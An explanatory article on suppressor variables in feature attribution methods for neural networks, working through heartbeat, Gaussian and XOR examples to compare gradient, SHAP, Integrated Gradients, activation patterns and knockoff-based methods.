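# Minimising false-positive attributions in explanations of non-linear neural networks

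## Suppressor variables and what counts as a false positive

A feature attribution method scores how important each input feature of a machine-learning model is to the model's prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the voltages at electrodes on a scalp or the entries in a patient's record. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make such models understandable, often apply these methods to neural networks, whose millions of parameters nobody can interpret directly. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map laid over the picture. Global methods produce one set of scores for the whole model, while local methods produce a new set for every input, so age may matter a lot in one patient's prediction and little in another's.

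A false-positive attribution occurs when an attribution method gives substantial importance to a feature that is irrelevant by the chosen standard. Research on this problem usually counts a feature as relevant only if it is statistically associated with the target, the quantity that the model is meant to predict. A suppressor variable has no such association but can still improve predictions by helping the model remove noise from other features. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and improves its prediction with a noise measurement from a region that the disease does not affect. Common attribution methods may highlight both regions, and a reader could easily conclude that the disease involves the healthy one.

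### Four standard methods

Gradient methods measure how fast the model's output changes as one feature changes slightly while the others stay fixed. Software for training neural networks computes these rates of change anyway, so the scores take almost no extra computation. A picture of the scores is called a saliency map. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the gradient for a feature is its weight, which is the same for every input.

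LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does not need access to the network's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. This model is called a local surrogate because it approximates the network around a single input. Its coefficients serve as the importance scores. For photographs, LIME divides the image into patches of neighbouring pixels and makes the copies by blanking out patches at random.

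Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when it joins the features already present, taken over every possible order of joining. Most networks cannot run with features missing, so the user must choose what replaces them, and that choice can change which features receive importance. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is the best-known family of approximations. Its member KernelSHAP fits the same kind of weighted linear surrogate as LIME but weights the copies differently.

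Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient for each feature along the way and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues also required attribution methods to meet a condition they called sensitivity, half of which is that a feature must score zero if the network's function does not depend on it. This is a reasonable check, but it concerns only the function. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) object in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such a condition leaves open whether an explanation is correct for the user's purpose, and that few attribution methods take account of how features in the training data relate to one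 another.

### A worked example with two features

The standard illustration comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal s, which an experimenter wants to recover, mixed with a disturbance d such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

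x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The signal s and the heartbeat d vary independently. A model can only estimate s imprecisely from x1 alone, but it can recover s exactly by subtracting x2, since x1 − x2 = (s + d) − d = s. The best linear model therefore gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1. Anyone who reads the size of these weights as importance will conclude that the two channels matter equally, even though x2 on its own is useless for predicting s.

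Suppose s is 1 and d is 3, so the channels read 4 and 3 and the model outputs 1. Among the standard methods, the gradient gives the channels scores of 1 and −1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives them 4 and −3. Shapley values are also 4 and −3 if zero stands in for an absent feature. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore give the channel that contains only heartbeat three quarters as much importance, in absolute value, as the channel that contains the brain signal.

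The two weights are equal in size only because both sensors record the heartbeat at the same strength. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give every term in the example its own coefficient, and the second channel's weight can then exceed the first's. Suppose the second sensor picks up the heartbeat at a tenth of its strength, so that x2 = 0.1d. The model must now compute x1 − 10x2 to cancel the heartbeat. The irrelevant channel therefore gets ten times the weight of the informative one because it records the heartbeat faintly, although it contains no information about the brain.

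Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, describe the same fact geometrically. They call the part of the data that varies with the target the signal, and the part that contains no information about it the distractor. To cancel the distractor, the weights must be at right angles to its direction, so they have to turn whenever that direction changes, whereas a change in the signal's direction only requires a change in their sign and size. The weights therefore mostly reflect the distractor. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) repeats this argument as a criticism of Integrated Gradients too, because it passes importance along the same weights.

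Although x2 has no association with s, it becomes informative about s once x1 is known. A reading of 4 on the first channel could come from many combinations of signal and heartbeat, but a reading of 3 on the second leaves only one. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes x1 as a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Knowing a collider's value makes its otherwise independent causes informative about each other.

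Whether the model appears to "use" the second channel depends on how x2 changes. If x2 is replaced with a different number and x1 is left alone, the output changes. If the heartbeat itself changes, both channels change together, so their difference and the output stay the same. Methods that alter one feature at a time make the first kind of change, whereas the second kind is what happens in the world the data came from. Haufe and colleagues (2026) make this point with a version of the example in which the signs differ, and they question whether phrases such as "using a feature" have a clear meaning in these cases.

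They also offer an everyday example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but is equally common at all ages. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading may be ordinary for a person of seventy and high for a person of twenty-five. A good model needs age as an input so that it can compare each reading with what is normal for the patient's age. An attribution method may then list age among the reasons for a diagnosis. Blood pressure corresponds to x1 here, and age to x2. The example is simplified, since many real diseases become more common with age, which would make age informative in its own right. In photographs, lighting and weather can also be suppressors. Haufe and colleagues hold that suppressors are widespread in real data, but they support this with examples like these rather than a count.

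### The history of the term

As *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) recounts, P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome could still improve a prediction through its correlation with the other predictors. He called such variables suppressors because they suppress the irrelevant variation in those predictors. Others extended the idea over the next fifty years, including A. J. Conger, who published a revised definition in 1974. The neuroimaging researchers of 2013 approached the problem from another direction and used the term distractors. Wilming, Budding and their co-authors connected the two terms when they tested attribution methods on data with known suppressors, and they cite both Horst and Conger for the term suppressor.

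Usage still varies a little. Strictly, the distractor is the disturbance d and the suppressor is x2, the feature through which the model can observe d, but Gjølbye and colleagues call d itself the suppressor in their version of the example. The difference matters because attribution methods score features, and the first channel is a relevant feature even though it also contains the distractor.

### Confounders, shortcuts and ignored features

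A suppressor is easy to confuse with a confounder, but only the confounder is associated with the target. A confounder influences both the target and another feature, creating a misleading association between them. Wilming and colleagues mention watermarks in image classification, where a mark can appear with one class of picture in the training data and be missing from the pictures the model is later used on.

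A shortcut feature, such as the watermark, predicts the label in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Highlighting the watermark in a heat map is a true positive by the statistical standard, and it usefully exposes a bad model. Attribution methods do not separate confounders like the watermark from suppressors like the heartbeat channel, so the heat map looks the same in both cases, although the right response differs. Removing the watermark may give a model that works better on new pictures, but removing the heartbeat channel leaves only x1 and makes the predictions worse.

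Some features never affect the model's output, and a method that gives them importance misdescribes the model. The sensitivity condition for Integrated Gradients rules out this mistake, but it does not stop a method from giving importance to suppressors, because the model's function depends on them.

### The statistical association property

Wilming and colleagues turned the statistical standard into a test in their benchmark paper. They distinguish the features that influence a model from those that statistically depend on the target. In the heartbeat example, the first set contains both channels and the second contains only x1. They propose that a method should pick its important features from the second set. Haufe and colleagues (2026) call this the statistical association property, which a method has if every feature to which it assigns significant importance is associated with the target.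 A feature Xj is associated with the target Y if the two are not independent, meaning that their joint probability differs somewhere from the product of their separate probabilities.

Proponents of this requirement describe it as necessary but not sufficient, because it does not require a method to find every associated feature and it allows importance for an associated feature that the model ignores. Even a method that gave every feature zero importance would satisfy it. Other researchers dispute that giving importance to x2 is an error. On their view, an explanation can aim for faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computes, and the model does use x2 in its computation.

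Non-linear problems raise a further difficulty because the definition applies to one feature at a time. Suppose a label is positive when two independent numbers have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, and each number is equally likely to be positive or negative. Neither number alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Read literally, the definition would count both as irrelevant. Gjølbye and colleagues use a problem of this type and add a third feature that contains only a distractor. They treat the third feature as the suppressor and the first two as relevant, which is sensible but requires knowing that the first two jointly determine the label. Designers of artificial test data know this because they placed the class information themselves, and they can record its location in a ground-truth mask, but nobody has such a mask for a hospital's records.

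### What goes wrong for users

Suppressors perhaps most easily mislead people who check models, because they compare an explanation with what they already know. A doctor is supposed to trust a model more if its flu prediction relies on sneezing and headache, and less if it relies on an irrelevant feature. This reasoning fails with suppressors, and the doctor may reject an accurate model because it corrects for something unrelated to the disease. Checks for discrimination can fail in the same way. If a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex, it may be exploiting a link between sex and the measure of job performance in its training data, or it may be correcting another measurement for a sex-related difference. These two cases call for opposite judgements, and the size of the attribution score does not show which one applies.

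Explanations can also mislead users who are planning interventions. Some users look for changes that would turn a bad prediction into a good one, such as a higher salary for a loan applicant, and assume that the real outcome would improve too. Suppose a blood test reads higher in the afternoon for everyone, and a model corrects for the hour of sampling. Editing the recorded hour could lower the predicted risk without making the patient healthier. The statistical association property would exclude the hour, but it would not make every remaining feature a good target for intervention. For example, a symptom is associated with its disease, but treating the symptom may leave the disease unchanged.

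In scientific work, a false positive can lead to a false finding. Wilming and colleagues describe a hypothetical disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model subtracts the difference, an attribution method shows the influence of sex, and a clinician concludes that sex affects the risk of disease. The 2013 neuroimaging paper gives a more drastic hypothetical case, in which a surgeon uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. Weights can be large where the signal is absent and small where it is present, so the surgeon could remove healthy tissue and miss the tissue that mattered.

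This danger is well known in brain research and has changed how people report results. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that such models often give weight to brain sources with no relevant signal because doing so cancels correlated noise. The paper therefore converts the weights into activation patterns, which measure how each feature varies with the model's output, before interpreting them. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* does the same for a model that predicts age from brain connectivity, warning that biological interpretations of the raw weights can be "severely misleading".

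## Mathematical results on standard methods, and the dispute over what they show

In the heartbeat example, the model can use the second channel to remove the disturbance completely, which is rarely possible with real measurements. In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues therefore studied a noisier version, in which the second feature removes only part of the noise. They derived the attributions that a range of methods would produce for the best possible model. They worked with formulas instead of a trained network, so the false positives they found cannot be due to bad training or a shortage of data.

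### A suppressor that removes part of the noise

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features are

x1 = y + n1

x2 = n2

The noise terms n1 and n2 are Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviations s1 and s2, and correlation c. The second feature, x2, has no association with the label, but it contains information about the noise in x1 unless c is zero. The best estimate of n1 from x2 is (c·s1/s2)·x2. The optimal classifier subtracts this estimate from x1 and predicts a label of 1 if the result is positive, so its weights are proportional to (1, −c·s1/s2).

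Suppose c is 0.8 and both standard deviations are 1. The weights are then proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8·x2 reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.36, and accuracy rises from 84% with x1 alone to 95% with both features. A classifier with only x2 would be right half the time.

The table gives the scores for this case, with the weights scaled as in the paper so that their squares add up to one. For scores that depend on the input, both features are 2, and Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zero. Several of the paper's formulas, including the one for Integrated Gradients, contain algebraic slips. Correcting them changes some of the numbers but not which methods mark x2.

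| Method | What it measures | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit change in the feature | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| LIME | Weights of a local surrogate | Proportional to the gradient | Proportional to the gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient along a path, times the feature's change | 1.56 | −1.25 |
| SHAP, marginal | Shapley values, with absent features drawn independently of the present ones | 1.56 | −1.25 |
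| SHAP, conditional | Shapley values, with absent features drawn to fit the present ones | 0.68 | −0.37 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that brings the input to the decision boundary | −0.24 | 0.20 |
| Partial dependence plot | Slope of the average output, with the other feature drawn independently | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| Pixel flipping | Increase in squared error when the feature is set to zero | 1.12 | 0.39 |
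| Permutation importance | Increase in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 2.34 | 0.78 |
| Shapley values of explained variance, retrained | Share of the variance explained, with a new model for each set of features | Not zero | Not zero |
| Shapley values of explained variance, one model | The same share, calculated from the full model's weights | 0.55 | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among inputs that share the feature's value | Varies | Flat |
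| FIRM | Spread of the M-plot's curve | Above zero | 0 |
| Activation pattern, unscaled | Covariance of the feature with the output | 1.06 | 0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output back to its inputs one layer at a time. It can give x2 a zero or non-zero score, depending on a reference point that the user chooses. Kindermans and colleagues found a choice that makes the score zero in linear models.

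Partial dependence plots and M-plots differ only in how they average over the other feature. At x2 = 1, a partial dependence plot combines that value with every value of x1 in the data. Those x1 values average zero, so the output averages −0.62. An M-plot uses only the inputs in which x2 is actually 1. In these inputs x1 averages 0.8, which the model cancels exactly by subtracting 0.8·x2, so the curve stays flat.

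Respecting the correlations between features is not enough to prevent false positives, since conditional SHAP respects them and still gives x2 a nonzero score. With two features, a Shapley value averages the effect of learning x2 first and the effect of learning it after x1. Learning x2 first does not change the expected output, for the same reason that the M-plot is flat. But if x1 is already known to be 2, the expected value of x2 is about 0.83. The actual value is 2, and the model subtracts 0.62 times the difference. The score of −0.37 is half of that correction.

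Keeping only the highest-ranked features does not reliably solve the problem either, because a suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature, as with the faintly recorded heartbeat.

A non-zero score for the suppressor is a counterexample, so one simple case is enough to show that a method lacks the statistical association property. A score of zero is weaker evidence that a method has the property, because the calculation covers only one linear model and a suppressor with no association with the target. Wilming and colleagues leave interacting features to future work. They also expect that suppressors in real data will often have a slight association with the target, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how much importance such features should receive.

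### Why deletion tests reward marking the suppressor

Researchers often test the faithfulness of an attribution method by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much worse the model performs. Pixel flipping is the best-known version for images, and permutation importance applies the same idea to whole datasets. Both can also serve as attribution methods, so they appear in the table.

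In the Gaussian example, removing x2 does make the model worse. With both features intact, the noise left after the subtraction has a variance of 0.36. Setting x2 to zero stops the subtraction and returns the variance to 1. Shuffling x2 does more harm because the model still subtracts 0.8·x2, but with a value from a different case. The subtraction then adds noise instead of cancelling it, and the variance rises to 1.64. Accuracy falls from 95% to 84% with zeroing and to 78% with shuffling.

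A deletion test therefore gives better scores to methods that mark x2. An explanation that gives x2 no importance implies that removing x2 will not reduce accuracy, so it scores badly when accuracy drops. Training a new model after each removal, as in the RemOve And Retrain test, would not help, since the new model would have only x1 and would also reach 84%. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these tests have the same limitation as the methods they are meant to evaluate. The tests correctly measure how much the model's performance depends on a feature, and it does depend on the suppressor, but a good score is not evidence that the highlighted features are associated with the target.

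### Explaining the function or the data

Many researchers would say that the methods in the table are right to mark x2. The clearest argument for this view comes from a dispute over SHAP. Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with conditional averages but used marginal averages in practice because they are much easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal averages were already correct, and warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

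One example is a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and in the data they are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional Shapley values give each input 0.25, even though the function ignores the second. Marginal Shapley values give the full 0.5 to the first input.

Janzing and colleagues support this with a causal argument that separates a feature of the real world, such as a patient's blood pressure, from the number entered into the program. Whatever causes the blood pressure, the entered number is a cause of the program's output. To find its contribution, they imagine entering a chosen value while the other inputs vary as they normally do, which leads to the marginal average. The "target" here is the program's output, not the disease or other outcome the program is meant to predict. By this reasoning,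 a score of −1.25 for the suppressor correctly describes the function.

Such a description has practical uses. If the sensor for x2 breaks and produces random readings with the usual spread, the classifier's accuracy falls to 78%, as it does when x2 is shuffled. An engineer who had seen only an explanation that gave x2 zero importance would have no warning of this. However, changing one feature while ignoring its relationship to the others can produce inputs that could never occur, and the model's response to them may be meaningless.

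Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the application. Their example for being true to the model is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal values than when they followed the conditional ones. The test almost guarantees this result, because for a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average. The experiment also measured only predicted risk, not actual defaults.

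To test which explanations are true to the data, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response using gene activity from patients with leukaemia. The response was the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they shared credit with genes that the Lasso had dropped. Marginal values recovered more of the genes with an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features, than with the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

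The gene experiment concerns informative features that the model overlooks, a different problem from suppression. Its simulated noise is independent of every gene, so no gene could help a model cancel it. Conditional Shapley values may be true to the data in that they follow its correlations, but they still violate the statistical association property in the Gaussian example.

Haufe and colleagues accept that some people, such as developers who want to remove unneeded inputs, need to know which features a model uses. They object to using the same scores to find errors in data, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions. The Gaussian example supports them, because the classifier's output is statistically independent of x2, as it was of the heartbeat, even though the function gives x2 a large weight. The dispute is therefore largely about what readers will take a high score to mean.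 *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the correct use of Shapley values as controversial.

### Three standards of relevance

The two sides apply different standards, and a further one is common in statistics. Each gives a precise meaning to the claim that a feature is relevant:

- **Use by the model:** changing the feature while holding the others fixed can change the output.
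- **Association given the other features:** the feature adds information about the target for someone who already knows the others.
- **Association alone:** the feature is informative about the target when nothing else is known, as the statistical association property requires.

Adding a third feature makes the differences easier to see. Suppose x3 is a copy of x1 with additional noise of its own. It is informative by itself, but it adds nothing to what x1 and x2 already provide, so the optimal classifier ignores it.

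| Feature | Used by the optimal model | Associated given the others | Associated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, the label plus noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x2, the suppressor | Yes | Yes | No |
| x3, the poor copy of x1 | No | No | Yes |

Once x1 is known, the suppressor x2 can be very strongly associated with the label. If x1 is 0 and nothing else is known, the label is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If x2 is −0.5, the noise in x1 was probably negative too, and the probability that the label is 1 rises to 90%. If x2 is instead 0.5, that probability falls to 10%.

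In this table, the model uses exactly those features that are associated with the label given the other features, but only because the model is optimal. A badly trained classifier might put no weight on the suppressor x2, even though x2 would still add information about the label once x1 is known. Both kinds of association are properties of the data and do not depend on the model.

What counts as a false positive therefore depends on the standard. Janzing and colleagues count importance for x3 as an error because the function ignores it, but the statistical association property allows it. Importance for x2 is an error only if a feature must be associated with the target by itself. Conditional Shapley values meet none of the three standards, because they generally give importance to both x2 and x3.

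### False-discovery control

Statisticians have long had methods for limiting false positives when they select features. The usual measure is the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. A researcher who caps it at 20% accepts that, on average, up to one in five selected features will be irrelevant.

Knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues extended to non-linear problems in *Panning for Gold* (2016), are one way to control this rate in complex models. For every real feature, the researcher generates an artificial one that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no additional information about the target. The researcher then trains a model on both sets and scores each feature's importance. An irrelevant feature should score higher than its knockoff about as often as it scores lower, so the number of features that score clearly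 lower estimates how many score clearly higher by luck. If 50 features score higher than their knockoffs by at least some margin and 10 score lower by at least the same margin, about 10 of the 50 are probably false, and the estimated rate is 20%.

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, adapted this procedure to neural networks. An ordinary network given both real features and knockoffs often failed to find the relevant features, so they added a layer in which each feature competes directly with its knockoff. They tested the network on simulated data with between 50 and 3,000 features, of which 10 or 30 were relevant, and set the target false discovery rate at 20%. The actual rate never exceeded 13%, and the network found at least 95% of the relevant features on average.

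These are good results, but they do not address suppressors. Lu and colleagues define the relevant features as a set that, once known, makes the target independent of the remaining features. In the Gaussian example, x2 still adds information about the label when x1 is known, so the set includes both features, and selecting the suppressor, x2, counts as a true discovery. With enough data, a perfectly accurate knockoff procedure would select x2.

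Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) follow the same approach in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*. They measure the importance of a network's weights by how strong a penalty on large weights must be to force them to zero. They count a selected variable as a false discovery if it does not appear in the true model. The best model for the Gaussian example contains the suppressor x2, so their definition also makes it a true discovery.

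False-discovery control limits mistakes relative to the researcher's chosen definition of relevance. Lu and colleagues mention that one can also test each feature's association with the target separately. The suppressor would then count as a false discovery, and the same statistical methods would help exclude it.

### Features that matter only together

Testing features separately fails when they matter only in combination, as with the label that depends on whether two numbers have the same sign. Similarly, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on when the switches are in different positions and off otherwise, a relationship called XOR ("exclusive or"). If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, neither switch's position alone is associated with whether the light is on.

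A model that predicts the light uses both switches, and each is highly informative once the other is known. They seem irrelevant only when each is judged by its own association with the light. The methods that correctly gave the Gaussian suppressor a score of zero relate one feature at a time to the output, so here they also exclude the only two features that matter. M-plots are flat for both switches, FIRM gives them zero importance, and their covariance with the model's output is zero.

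The first switch is unassociated with the light only if the second is up exactly half the time, which would be rare in real data. If the second switch is up 60% of the time, the light is on in 40% of cases when the first switch is up and in 60% when it is down. But this association depends on how often people leave the second switch up, and it greatly understates how much the first switch matters. The second switch remains unassociated with the light as long as the first is up half the time.

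The problem is awkward for Haufe and colleagues because they want explanations to support scientific discovery, and their example is a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors. They consider the statistical association property necessary for this purpose. But if two genes affected a disease the way the switches affect the light, a method with that property would have to give both genes zero importance.

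One could fix this by counting a feature as relevant if it belongs to a group that jointly predicts the target. The switches would then count as relevant, but so would the suppressor x2, since x1 and x2 jointly predict the label. A stricter rule could count only groups that contain no smaller predictive group. This would still include the pair of switches but exclude x2, because x1 already predicts the label alone.

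Even the stricter rule fails on a simple form of encryption. A sender wants to transmit a message of a single bit, 0 or 1, and chooses a random key that is also 0 or 1. The sender transmits 0 if the message and the key are the same and 1 if they differ. A model receives the transmitted bit and the key, and has to recover the message. The key has nothing to do with the content of the message and is useful only for undoing the disguise, which makes it a suppressor. Yet the data look exactly like the data from the staircase:

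| First switch, or transmitted bit | Second switch, or key | Light, or message | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

No calculation based on these data alone can assign importance to both switches but not to the key, because it would have to give different answers for the same table. The two cases differ causally because the switches cause the light to go on or off, whereas the message and the key together cause the transmitted bit.

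Martin and Haufe (2026) give essentially this answer in *cc-Shapley*. They agree that looking at features one at a time is insufficient, and extend the criticism to earlier corrections from Haufe's group and to the method of Gjølbye and colleagues. Their example multiplies two features that are each 0 or 1. This does not quite work, because each feature is then informative alone, but it does work with values of −1 and 1.

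Martin and Haufe propose to measure a feature's importance while setting the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Setting the transmitted bit by hand removes its dependence on the message and the key, so the key gives no information about the message and receives no importance. If someone sets one switch by hand, the other still controls the light and keeps its importance. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature receives zero importance whenever the causal diagram implies that it is independent of the target, and they build this idea into a causal version of Shapley values.

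They also redefine a suppressor as any feature connected to the target through a collider, even if the feature is itself informative. A feature can then be partly a suppressor and partly informative, and the intervention is meant to remove only the misleading part of its importance.

The solution requires a causal diagram of how the data arose, which researchers often do not have and usually cannot recover from the data alone. It also assumes that each feature means the same thing in every case. This is reasonable for a blood test, but a pixel may show part of a dog in one photograph and part of the sky in another.

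## Derivations for linear models and for networks corrected layer by layer

Explaining a linear model without marking the suppressor requires only the covariances between the features, not a causal diagram. Haufe and colleagues derived the correction in their 2013 neuroimaging paper. A linear model's weights specify how to extract a signal from the features, but a neuroscientist usually wants to know which features contain the signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore gave each model a counterpart that predicts the features from the model's output. The coefficients of this counterpart are the activation pattern.

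### The activation pattern

Suppose a linear model has weights w and output f = w·x. Its counterpart writes each feature as a multiple of the output plus a remainder:

xj = aj·f + ej

The remainder ej must be uncorrelated with f, so that aj·f includes everything in the feature that varies linearly with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with f therefore eliminates the remainder:

Cov(xj, f) = aj·Var(f)

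Since f is a weighted sum of the features, its covariances with them are Σx·w, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the features. Dividing by the output's variance gives the pattern, a = Σx·w / Var(f). The general formula, for a model with several outputs, is

A = Σx W Σs⁻¹

Here W has one column of weights for each output, and Σs is the covariance matrix of the outputs. Suppose a model of the two-channel recording outputs both the brain signal, x1 − x2, and the heartbeat, x2. The columns of A are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), because the brain signal appears only in the first channel and the heartbeat in both.

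In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.8, the weights are (1, −0.8). The variance of x1 is 2, half of it from the label and half from the noise. The variance of x2 is 1, and the covariance between the features is 0.8. The product Σx·w is therefore

x1: 2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 1.36

x2: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0

The output's variance is also 1.36, so the pattern is (1, 0), which matches the label's coefficients in the two features. The suppressor's entry is 0 because the positive covariance with the output that comes from its correlation with x1 is cancelled by its own negative weight.

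### When the suppressor comes back

The derivation assumes that the model is linear and that none of its outputs is a combination of the others. Every such model has exactly one activation pattern, however badly it fits. But the pattern relates the features to the model's output, not to the target, and a poor model's output still contains noise that a good model would remove. Haufe and colleagues warn that features containing only noise will then have non-zero values in the pattern too. The table shows what happens in the Gaussian example when the weight on x1 stays at 1 and the weight on x2 is wrong.

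| Weight on x2 | Accuracy | Pattern for x1 | Pattern for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 94% | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| −0.8 (optimal) | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 92% | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 84% | 1 | 0.40 |

The last row is the most awkward for the method. The model ignores x2, which has no association with the label, yet x2 still gets a score of 0.40 because the model's output is x1, which shares noise with x2. Haufe and colleagues sensibly recommend checking a model's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern. But a model with 92% accuracy would probably pass this check, and its pattern still gives the suppressor about a quarter of the informative feature's score.

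Regularisation, which penalises large weights so that a model does not fit chance fluctuations, can cause this error. Ridge regression with a penalty equal to the variance of x2 produces the −0.4 in the table, after both weights are scaled by the same factor. A very strong penalty moves the model towards the last row. But with little data, some regularisation usually brings the output closer to the target and so improves the pattern. Haufe and colleagues advise choosing the strength of the penalty by a sound statistical procedure such as cross-validation.

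Even a well-chosen model has to estimate the covariances from a sample. With 100 cases, chance alone will typically give x2 a score about a tenth as large as that of x1, so a small non-zero score needs a statistical test before anyone interprets it. A score of zero doesn't rule out a non-linear association, since covariance captures only linear association.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 channels, which mixed a class signal with a stronger distractor and random noise. Over 100 data sets of 1,000 measurements each, the activation patterns correlated with the true map of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights, depending on the regularisation. The weights were consistently large in one corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. In real recordings of a resting person's brain waves, a single electrical source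 could account almost perfectly for each of five patterns, but not for the corresponding weights, as would be expected if the patterns reflect how electrical activity spreads through the head.

In the simulation, the covariance of each channel with the class label recovered the signal just as well, without any model. This is because ordinary least-squares regression gives the weights Σx⁻¹·Cov(x, y), where y is the target. Multiplying them by Σx leaves Cov(x, y), so the activation pattern is the list of covariances between the features and the target, up to scale. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the model adds nothing beyond separate tests of each feature. The equivalence is only approximate for regularised models and for logistic regression. The pattern is more useful when no target is available to correlate with the features, as when an algorithm separates a recording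 into unknown sources.

### Splitting a neuron's input into signal and distractor

Kindermans and colleagues extended the correction to neural networks by applying it to one neuron at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, y = w·x, as a linear model does. The inputs x are pixels in the lowest layer and the outputs of other neurons in higher layers. In most image networks, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative sums with zero.

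The method splits each neuron's input into a signal and a distractor, x = s + d. The signal must produce the whole output, so w·s = y, and the distractor must produce none of it, so w·d = 0. More than one split meets these conditions. In the heartbeat example, with readings of 4 and 3 and weights of 1 and −1, the correct signal is (1, 0) and the distractor is (3, 3). A signal of (0, −1) and a distractor of (4, 4) also meet both conditions, but this split would place the brain signal in the channel that records only the heartbeat.

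Kindermans and colleagues therefore introduced a quality criterion. If an estimator S(x) has found the whole signal, the remaining input should contain no information about the neuron's output. They search for the weighted sum of the remainder that best predicts the output and subtract its correlation from 1:

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

The correct split leaves only the heartbeat, so it scores 1. The wrong one leaves s + d in both channels. If the brain signal and the heartbeat have equal variance, this remainder has a correlation of 0.71 with the output, so the score is 0.29.

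To find a good estimator, Kindermans and colleagues first assume that the signal is proportional to the output, S(x) = a·y. The remainder is uncorrelated with the output only if a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y), which is the activation pattern again. Earlier methods for networks relied on other, often unstated, assumptions about the signal. The table compares two of these assumptions with Kindermans and colleagues' assumption, using the heartbeat readings. A neuron's contributions are its weights multiplied by the estimated signal.

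| Assumed signal | Methods | Estimated signal | Contributions to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input | Layer-wise relevance propagation (basic rule) | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| The part along the weights | DeConvNet, Guided Backprop | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| The part along the pattern | PatternNet, PatternAttribution | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

DeConvNet and Guided Backprop are variants of the gradient that treat ReLUs differently. They display an estimated signal, so their row lists the contributions one would get by multiplying that signal by the weights.

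The linear estimator worked well in the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, but left much of the signal behind in the dense layers near the output. Kindermans and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU. Since it discards negative sums anyway, training only has to teach the neuron to cancel distractors in inputs that activate it, and the inputs that do not may contain different ones. They therefore use one pattern, a₊, for inputs with a positive sum and another, a₋, for the rest. The pattern for active inputs is

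a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]·E[y])

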